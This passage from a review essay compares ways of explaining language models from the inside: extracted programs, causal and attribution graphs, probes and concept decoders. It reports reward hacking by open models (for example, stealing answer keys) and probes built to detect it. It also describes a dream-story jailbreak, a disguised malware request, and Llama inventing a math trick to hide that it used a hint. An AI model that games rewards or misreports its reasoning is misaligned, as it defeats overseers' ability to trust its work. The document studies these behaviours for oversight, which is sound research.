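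Even a well-chosen sample leaves readers to form their own rules. Suppose two people study the six snippets for the party-colour feature. One concludes that it fires on a colour word followed by "Party", the other that it fires on a colour word that names a political party. Both rules fit all six snippets, but only the second covers "The Greens lost four seats". Adding that sentence to the sample would rule one of them out, but nobody would know to add it until the two people had put their rules into words.

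Models have similar trouble. *BrainExplore* (2025), which looks for visual concepts in recordings of human brain activity, found that models shown several images at once often gave wrong or overly general descriptions of what the images had in common. It instead used one model to caption each image and another to propose 3 to 12 hypotheses from the captions.

A prediction test can show that a reader's rule works without revealing what the rule is. The grandmaster who solved two of the four new puzzles may have learned AlphaZero's concept, or may only have become more willing to consider giving up the queen.

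## The case for programs and formulas

A program is a fully stated rule, whereas people who learn a rule from examples may be unable to state it. Running the program on a new input gives a definite prediction, and if that prediction fails, the program is wrong. A label gives no prediction until a person or a language model interprets it, so a failed prediction may be the fault of either the label or the interpreter.

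Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, show how code can expose an error. They studied small transformers designed so that software can convert them to Python. One had learned to replace each number in a list with the number of times it occurs, so that [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. It got every list in a random test set right, but a tool that searches for counterexamples found that the program gave a count of six for a list of seven 4s. The code counted the 4s correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven. (This can't explain every failure, since a similar network also got some counts of six wrong.) After the researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained, five new networks answered all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers correctly. The description "counts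 how often each number occurs" fits the faulty network on nearly every input but doesn't reveal the fault.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known formula from inside a network concerns modular addition, which starts again from zero at a fixed number, as the hours on a clock do. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. To add *a* and *b*, the network scores each possible answer *c* by summing terms of the form

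cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

where *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number that sets the frequency of the term. The highest score wins.

Take *p* = 7, *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *k* = 1. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. The network places the numbers around a circle, a seventh of a turn apart, and represents each by its coordinates (cosine first, then sine). The number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). The attention and feed-forward steps combine them:

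cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*) = −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78

The point (0.62, 0.78) is one seventh of a turn round the circle, which is the position of 1. The last step compares this point with the position of every answer:

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
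| Score at *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score at *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the best wrong answer, and with two it scores 1.60 higher. When the modulus is 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 at any single frequency, so the extra frequencies matter more, and the network used five.

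Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's also reduced the error, so what the formula leaves out seems to be mostly noise. The formula also helped to explain training. Such networks first memorise the training examples, and their accuracy on new sums jumps much later. The researchers tracked the five frequencies and found that the circular method had been developing gradually before the jump.

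The words "it adds modulo 113" and the one-line program `(a + b) % 113` would both fit a network that calculates each sum and one that had memorised all 12,769. A sentence can also describe the method, by explaining that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. But a formula for that method also gives a score for every wrong answer, which researchers can compare with the network's score.

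### Two algorithms with the same answers

Such a comparison helped Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, to identify a second algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. Another network, which had to give every token equal attention, was just as accurate but used a method they call the Pizza. It averages the positions of the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The score for each frequency is

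|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the network less certain when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, as these scores for the right answer show (*p* = 7, *k* = 1):

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

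Many networks use neither method. Of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, only 34% of those with one layer and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm that covers the variants. Without such an algorithm, a formula describes a particular network, and researchers have to check it again on the next network that learns the same task.

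### From networks to code

Nanda and colleagues found their formula by hand. Others have tried to develop a routine way to turn networks into programs, starting with a language suited to transformers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. The `select` operation marks the positions that each position should attend to, `aggregate` combines the values at those positions, and other operations transform each position separately, as feed-forward layers do. To count how often each letter occurs in "abbc", a program selects, for each position, all the positions that hold the same letter and counts them, which gives 1, 2, 2, 1.

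*Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can test their tools on the resulting networks because they know which programs the networks run, though Tracr doesn't explain any trained network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections, with 121 and 86 programs. Compiled networks are somewhat artificial, because their attention is all-or-nothing and they often have more layers than they need.

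*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced the convertible networks that Lee and colleagues later studied. Each attention head reads named variables and follows a matching rule, and each feed-forward layer is a lookup table. Early in training, a head can use a mixture of variables, but training gradually narrows the mixture to one. This narrowing can reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues had a partly trained network that added numbers correctly 90.5% of the time, but the program they extracted from it was correct only 14.2% of the time.

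Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract code from networks without such restrictions. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits. MIPS replaces the clusters with bits, tabulates how the network moves between them, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. It found:

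```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the current digits of the two numbers, `a` is the digit of the answer, and `b` is the carry. The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is ordinary column addition, and the researchers used a verification tool to prove that it works for any binary numbers. MIPS fails on networks that store continuously varying quantities, such as networks that find the most common number.

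In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate an entire ordinary transformer into a dialect of RASP. The translation is exact if certain rescaling steps in the network can be treated as linear. They then delete everything that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replace what remains with simple operations. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the translation had 16,201,616 lines. The final program had three, which count how often each character appears and output the one with the highest count.

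All of these networks were small, and most had a single algorithmic task. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked on general language models but explained only which tokens each attention head attends to, not what information it moves. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of a head's attention on some sentences and asked for a Python function that predicts it. They scored each program with the intersection over union that Mu and Andreas used, with amounts of attention in place of pixels. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is (0.8 + 0)/(1 + 0.2) = 0.67. The best program for each head scored 0.69 on average for GPT-2 and 0.79 for the largest model, although an appendix gives 0.61 for GPT-2.

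Because code can run inside the model, Hayes and colleagues could also test their programs by replacing heads with them, which can't be done with labels. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose slowly as they replaced more heads. But some heads matter little. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone, so the small effect of the first replacements is weak evidence for those programs. In the other two models in this test, programs did better than deletion throughout. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best-fitting program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Many of the programs are evidently generic, and several just attend to the first token.

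| Method | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | Transformers compiled from RASP programs | Program known in advance |
| Friedman and colleagues | Transformers with 1 to 3 layers and 4 or 8 heads per layer | Over 99% accuracy on 5 of 7 algorithmic tasks |
| MIPS | Recurrent networks with 1 to 81 numbers in the hidden state | Correct program for 32 of 62 tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | Transformers with up to 4 layers and 4 heads per layer | Short program for 17 of 28 tasks |
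| Hayes and colleagues | Language models with 144 to 704 heads | 25% of heads replaced, with perplexity up by as little as 16% |

These studies define success differently. Friedman and colleagues counted correct tokens, which can overstate how well a program works. Lee and colleagues' best initial program for ranking numbers by frequency got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers. Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it matched the network's full output on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks where a network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, and on none of the other six. They conclude that networks with a general method often contain a short program, while the others probably rely on something more tangled.

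### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to build networks that could be described more briefly. They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the strengths of connections) to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it, called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

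The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the position where the first neuron detected a quotation mark and copies the second neuron's value from there.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. With an invented threshold, it amounts to:

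```
def closing(tokens):
    depth = tokens.count("[") / len(tokens)
    return "]]" if depth > 0.15 else "]"
```

Two open brackets divided by 10 tokens is 0.2, and the function correctly returns two closing brackets. In a nested list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05, and it wrongly returns one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. The long-list attack also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, so the circuit had revealed a weakness that other networks share.

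*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. Explaining each of three circuits in detail took a researcher about a day, even though the team had picked those circuits because they looked simple. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with learned translations between the two models' activations, and restricting the sparse model to an important behaviour such as deception. In an early test, they altered the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary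 model paired with it, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

### When the code is too long to read

The main objection is that short programs may exist only for simple tasks. As a partial exception, Friedman and colleagues also trained a network that can be converted into a program to find the names of people, places and organisations in news reports, and it did slightly better than a standard transformer (an F1 score of 76.1 against 70.5). But they describe such a program as a collection of separately readable rules rather than a single algorithm. Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to express a whole language model, because the model's training data is so varied, though the model may contain short programs for particular tasks. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex things in ways that can't be described simply.

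A faithful program for a large model could then be as unreadable as its weights. Even a small transformer can produce baffling code. Lee and colleagues' programs for ranking numbers by frequency each have more than 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned components, and the researchers never worked out the full algorithm. They could still trace individual errors. Given [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], one program should have answered [4, 3, 1] but put 4 in second place as well. Without the count of 4s, the scores for second place were 15.9 for the answer 3 and 15.8 for the answer 4. The program's readable code counted the four 4s correctly, but the weights attached to that count, stored in a table of learned numbers, took 8.6 points from the answer 3 and only 1.4 from the answer 4.

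Checking a program also takes much longer as inputs grow. For one task, the counterexample tool took about 100 minutes to check inputs with a total length of seven tokens, and had not finished checking length eight after eight hours. Lee and colleagues could still run the program on every input of that length, but testing every input won't work for a language model's prompts.

One reply is that software can sometimes simplify a cluttered program, as when Huang and colleagues cut 16 million lines to three. MIPS extracted two programs for adding the last five numbers in a list. One stores the numbers and adds them. The other, which MIPS produced without its simplification steps, contains lines such as `next_a = -b+c+190`. Both are correct, so the second is hard to read because of how the network happened to encode the numbers, not because of the task. Some tasks, however, may have no simple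 program.

### Names in the code

Programs also don't avoid words entirely, because their variables need names. In the binary adder, a reader has to realise that `b` is the carry. Friedman and colleagues' program for news reports divides words into numbered groups, and words in one group make the program more likely to classify a name that follows them as a place. They describe the group as including prepositions such as "at" and "In", but its most common words also include "Saturday" and "match". Renaming the group `PREPOSITION` would make the code easier to read but would misdescribe some of the words in it.

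The bracket circuit has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues call one of its signals "nesting depth". Someone who trusted that name would expect the signal to stay the same as a list gets longer, but the arithmetic shows that it falls. A program has an advantage over a label here, because a bad name in a program can mislead a reader but doesn't change the output, and anyone who doubts the name can run the code.

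The most ambitious reply to the problem of length is that AI systems could read the code. An AI reader could search a million lines for the parts that affect a given answer, alter them and run the result. Gao and colleagues expect that large circuits may need automated interpretation, and suspect that a lack of good units of analysis is holding this automation back. Sparse circuits might supply those units, but Gao and colleagues haven't shown that an AI system can make sense of a very large circuit.

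If the AI reader is also the overseer, it can act on what it finds in the code. An AI reader that reports to a person will probably do so in words, and the person again has to decide whether to believe a description. But the person can test a claim such as "the model closes long lists incorrectly because it averages over the whole text" by trying a longer list and checking whether the program and the model both close it incorrectly.

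## The case for causal graphs

When a model does something unexpected, an overseer usually wants to know why, and what would have made it act differently. Both are questions about causes. Each arrow in a causal graph is a prediction that changing one quantity inside the model will change another, and anyone who can edit the model's activations can test it. An overseer can follow the arrows back from a behaviour to its causes, then predict what the model would do without one of them. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) hold that explaining anything means identifying what made a difference to it, answering what-if questions about it, and showing how someone could in principle control it. They also treat a program as a causal model whose variables are the nodes.

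### Swapping one value in a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it works in two steps:

`first number, second number → first sum`

`first sum, third number → answer`

To test this, the researcher takes two inputs, 2 + 3 + 4 and 6 + 1 + 9. In the graph, the first sums are 5 and 7. Putting the 7 in place of the 5 changes the answer to the first problem from 9 to 7 + 4 = 11. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. This means running it on 6 + 1 + 9, saving the activation at the place that supposedly stores the first sum, and pasting it in while the network works on 2 + 3 + 4. Such a swap is called an interchange intervention. The network's answer depends on what the place really stores:

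| What the place stores | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The first sum | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Only the first number | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| The second number plus the third | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| The final answer | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Causal abstraction is the general version of this idea. A mapping pairs each variable in the graph with a part of the network. The graph is accurate under that mapping if changing a variable in the graph and changing its counterpart in the network always give the same result. In practice, researchers try many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the graph and the network give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls a graph an exact abstraction at 100% and an approximate one below that.

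The network may not store the first sum in a single neuron. Suppose one neuron holds the first sum plus the third number, and another holds the first sum minus the third number. They hold 9 and 1 on the first problem, and 16 and −2 on the second. Swapping only the first neuron makes the answer 16, and swapping only the second leaves it at 9. But the average of the two neurons is always the first sum, so the researcher can change that average from 5 to 7 while leaving the third number at 4. The neurons then hold 11 and 3, and the network answers 11.

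*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method that learns such directions from examples of swaps. Geiger and colleagues applied it to a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. No set of neurons corresponded to these steps, but the algorithm fitted after a rotation of the activation space.

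### Drawing a graph for one prompt

The swap test requires a graph to start with. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to draw one, called an attribution graph, from the model's activity on a single prompt. One of the paper's prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The method has six steps.

1. **Replace the feed-forward steps.** The researchers train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but uses its features to predict what a feed-forward step will output from its input. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

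2. **Correct the errors.** The features don't reproduce the model exactly. For the prompt under study, the researchers add an error node wherever the replacement differs from the original, so that the final outputs match. They also hold attention fixed at the pattern the model used on that prompt.

3. **Compute the influences.** Each feature's input is now a simple sum. One feature's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection. With invented figures, suppose a feature that promotes "DA" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Digital" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from an "Analytics" feature, and 0.8 from an error node. Its total input is 4, and "Digital" supplies half of it.

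4. **Prune.** To decide which nodes matter, the researchers multiply these shares along each path to the output and add up the paths. If the "DA" feature supplies 0.4 of the input to the output "DAG", the path from "Digital" through it counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes a graph ten times smaller and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.

5. **Label and group.** The researchers read the texts on which each feature fires and the words it promotes, and write a label. They then merge features that play the same role. Three features fired on "Digital", each in different contexts, but here only the initial D matters, so they became one node. No automatic method of grouping was good enough to replace this work.

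6. **Intervene.** Finally, the researchers return to the original model, reverse the sign of a node's activations, and see whether later nodes change as the graph predicts. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the node that promotes "DA".

The graph for "36+59=" shows why this is useful. Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the answer along parallel paths. Some estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, from 6 + 6. The graph therefore correctly predicted which path would be disrupted, but not the exact result.

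Across many pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second changed when the first was removed. Predictions from the graph are reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse further on, because errors accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues also call their checks coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features, and they chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect.

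### What the graphs leave out

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Their published case studies are therefore successes from a larger set of attempts.

Error nodes are one cause of failure, because they influence other nodes but have no explanation themselves. In an example graph for a small 18-layer model, features and input tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because every path stops when it reaches an error node. In another case, Claude refused a request for malware that had been disguised with scrambled capitals and letters. Almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered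 the refusal. An overseer would particularly want an explanation for prompts like this one, but the transcoder is likely to do badly on them because they look unlike its training data.

Fixing the attention pattern causes another gap. When the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. After further investigation, the researchers found three other features that seem to fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. The original graphs also show only active features, though a model sometimes acts as it does because a feature is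 inactive. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher has to know that these features should have been active.

Much of the work since then has made the method available for more models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is an open library tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for sentences in a model's written reasoning to find where the reasoning doesn't match the computation.

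*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the graphs to image generators, where they still need error nodes, and measures how much is missing. The median gap was 20% of the input to the feature under study for FLUX.1[dev] and 43% for SD3.5-medium. The second figure is higher partly because SD3.5-medium's features are so weak that a small absolute error looks large. The influences in the graphs had median rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.57, respectively, with the measured effects of removing features.

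*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) avoids error nodes by limiting what its graphs explain. They cover only what changed when developers turned a base model into a reasoning model, and they explain text from the base model plus a transcoder trained to imitate that change. Graphs of text from the real reasoning model would still need error nodes.

A more radical solution would be to use the model's own neurons as nodes, which would avoid the errors introduced by replacing them. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role, if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. But Ameisen and colleagues found in tests that transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons, even when the neurons' weaker activations were ignored.

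### The words on the nodes

The arrows in an attribution graph are numbers, but the nodes still have names, and choosing them takes skill. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human labels more reliable. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

Even experts mislabel features. Addition is unusually easy to study, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plot when it fires. When Ameisen and colleagues compared these plots with labels they had written from ordinary text, they found many errors. They had labeled one feature as firing when the sum ends in 5, but it fired only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They ask how much worse the errors must be for dozens of similar features related to refusing requests, where no such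 plot exists.

Grouping features makes the names even less exact. The team found twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. There was none, so a node called "say 'during'" stands for different features on different prompts. The "Michael Jordan" node in another graph includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". The feature's other meaning is irrelevant to that prompt, but the label would mislead a reader who took it as a general description.

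A causal graph limits the damage from a wrong name, because a reader can check the name against the node's inputs and effects. If the feature for 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", it would also receive input from numbers ending in 7 and 8, and it doesn't. A label on its own can't be checked this way. As in a program, a wrong name also leaves the rest intact, so an engineer can still suppress the right node. But an overseer who wants to know whether the model refused out of concern for the user or because it recognised a test has to rely on the names, and for that purpose the graph is no more reliable than its labels.

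### Many graphs for one network

Researchers usually talk about finding *the* mechanism, as if there were only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including:

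`(A or B) and not (A and B)`

`(A and not B) or (B and not A)`

The outputs are the same, but the intermediate variables differ, so these are different accounts of how the answer comes about.

The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so perfect accuracy did not show which algorithm the network used.

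The median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because it had less spare capacity, but still left more than one explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ from these toy networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

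Ameisen and colleagues drew two graphs of a language model's computation on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, as well as Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. With a cross-layer transcoder, the repeated Copenhagen features collapsed into the first layer and the reinforcement disappeared. The second graph is easier to read, but if the model uses that reinforcement, the graph misrepresents how the model works.

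### Limiting the mapping

Another result challenges the definition of causal abstraction itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes that each input produces a distinct activation. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then, in effect, identify the inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The mapping is then performing the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

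This also happened in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which represents the order of the names. With flexible mappings, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random parameters, which can't do the task.

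Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple mappings, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. On the same task, these mappings came close to a perfect fit only after the model was trained, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But a simple mapping may miss anything the network stores in a more complicated way. Small networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols in a more complicated way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that does so for a variable it uses, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide in advance how complicated a mapping should be.

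They think testing mappings on new inputs is more promising. When they trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests it had memorised the names. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings to allow.

Neither remedy is sufficient. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man (−1) or a woman (1). Nothing in the model reads this neuron. A second number controls the verb, which is plural if the number is positive. To add figures to the example, suppose "the man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb. A researcher then takes the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes, and replaces the man's component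 along it with the woman's. This adds (1, 1) to the man's values, giving (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". The mapping is linear, and the swap would work just as well on examples that weren't used to find the direction.

The researchers found the same pattern in a case where the graph was plausible. A benchmark included a proposed graph in which Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping succeeded on held-out sums. When the researchers deleted the part of the activation that the mapping used, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed the supposed carry, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing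 part. The model may still represent a carry in some other way.

A graph should therefore pass at least two tests, one using swaps on new kinds of input and one deleting the parts it marks as important. More than one graph may pass both. Méloux and colleagues consider accepting this, on the grounds that an explanation only has to support prediction and control. Any graph that correctly predicts the effect of switching off a feature would then be good enough for someone deciding which feature to switch off. But it wouldn't be enough for someone who has to explain why the model acted, because two graphs with equally good predictions may imply different reasons.

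## The case for predictors that nobody has to read

If an explanation only has to support prediction and control, perhaps the overseer doesn't need to understand it. People trust smoke alarms without knowing how they detect smoke. On this view, an overseer needs only correct forecasts of what a model will do and a warning when it misbehaves. Researchers are pursuing this idea with probes that return a single number, models trained to answer questions about another model, and formal arguments that a computer can check.

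### One number

A probe can consist of a single direction. To find it, researchers average the activations for texts that have some property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. Suppose the averages are (3, 1, 2) for code that cheats on a task and (1, 1, 1) for honest code. The difference is (2, 0, 1). An activation of (2, 5, 2) then scores 2 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 6, while (1, 5, 0) scores 2. With a threshold of 4, the probe flags only the first activation.

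Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) used this method to find a direction for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, for example by stealing the answer key. The researchers computed the direction from simple synthetic examples of code and built probes to detect it in real work. The probes caught cases that language models missed when monitoring the written reasoning, and worked on data well beyond their training examples.

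The researchers also measured how often three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) hacked on three benchmarks for AI agents. The rate ranged from 50% to 96% of runs. They defined hacking broadly, to include reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions as well as more obvious cheating.

Having a second language model judge every transcript is slow and expensive when there are many of them, and Goodfire mentions an investigation at Anthropic that involved 481 million. A probe is faster and cheaper because it only multiplies and adds numbers that the model has already computed. With one, a developer could pause a training run as soon as hacking begins, or find the broken tasks that encourage it.

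The alarm can sound without anyone reading anything, but the researchers still had to find out what their direction stood for. To do so, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computer makers designing processors to do well on speed tests, and another described an image program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These examples support the interpretation, but both passages only describe gaming a measure. A probe based on this direction might therefore also fire when a model merely discusses cheating, which researchers could check by running it on honest conversations about the subject.

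### A predictor that takes questions

A probe answers one question, chosen in advance. Activation oracles accept any question, but they take the whole activation as input, so it is hard to tell which part of it led to an answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead passes the information through a narrow channel that people can inspect.

Their system has an encoder and a decoder, and they trained it to explain Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder holds 32,768 features, which the paper calls concepts. At each token it computes

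*c* = TopK(*Wa* + *b*)

where *a* is Llama's activation, *W* and *b* are learned, and TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If there were only five features, with scores of 0.4, 3.1, −0.2, 2.5 and 1.9, and the encoder kept two, the result would be (0, 3.1, 0, 2.5, 0). A learned step turns this list back into a vector and passes it to the decoder, a copy of Llama with some additional trained weights. The decoder also receives a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to choose features that are useful for many questions.

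The encoder is trained to help the decoder predict text, whereas an SAE is trained to rebuild the activation. The researchers split each passage of web text into three parts of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two parts, the encoder takes the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The loss is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens in the third part, where *p* is the probability the decoder gave to the correct token. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 contribute 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. This stage rewards predicting the actual web text, not the text Llama would generate. The researchers also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions, but the results were slightly worse.

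They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as the user's job. To get reliable answers, they kept only conversations in which several of Llama's replies were consistent with the assumption. They left age and gender out of this training, and on questions about those the system eventually matched a decoder that reads the whole activation, like Pan and colleagues'.

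The more interesting tests concern things that Llama does not report about itself. In one, the researchers got Llama to give dangerous instructions by hiding the request in a story about a dream. When asked what the assistant was thinking about, the decoder mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama, did so less than 30% of the time. In another test, Llama had to name a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to describe an invented mathematical trick. The decoders were much better at revealing the hint.

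The narrow channel reduces performance. The version that did best on the prime numbers had its 16-feature limit removed after training. With the limit in place, the decoder had some success only when trained on the most data. Removing the limit also more than tripled the score on another kind of disguised request. More data generally helped, but the features' interpretability levelled off at around 100 million tokens, and SAEs with 50 active features overtook them.

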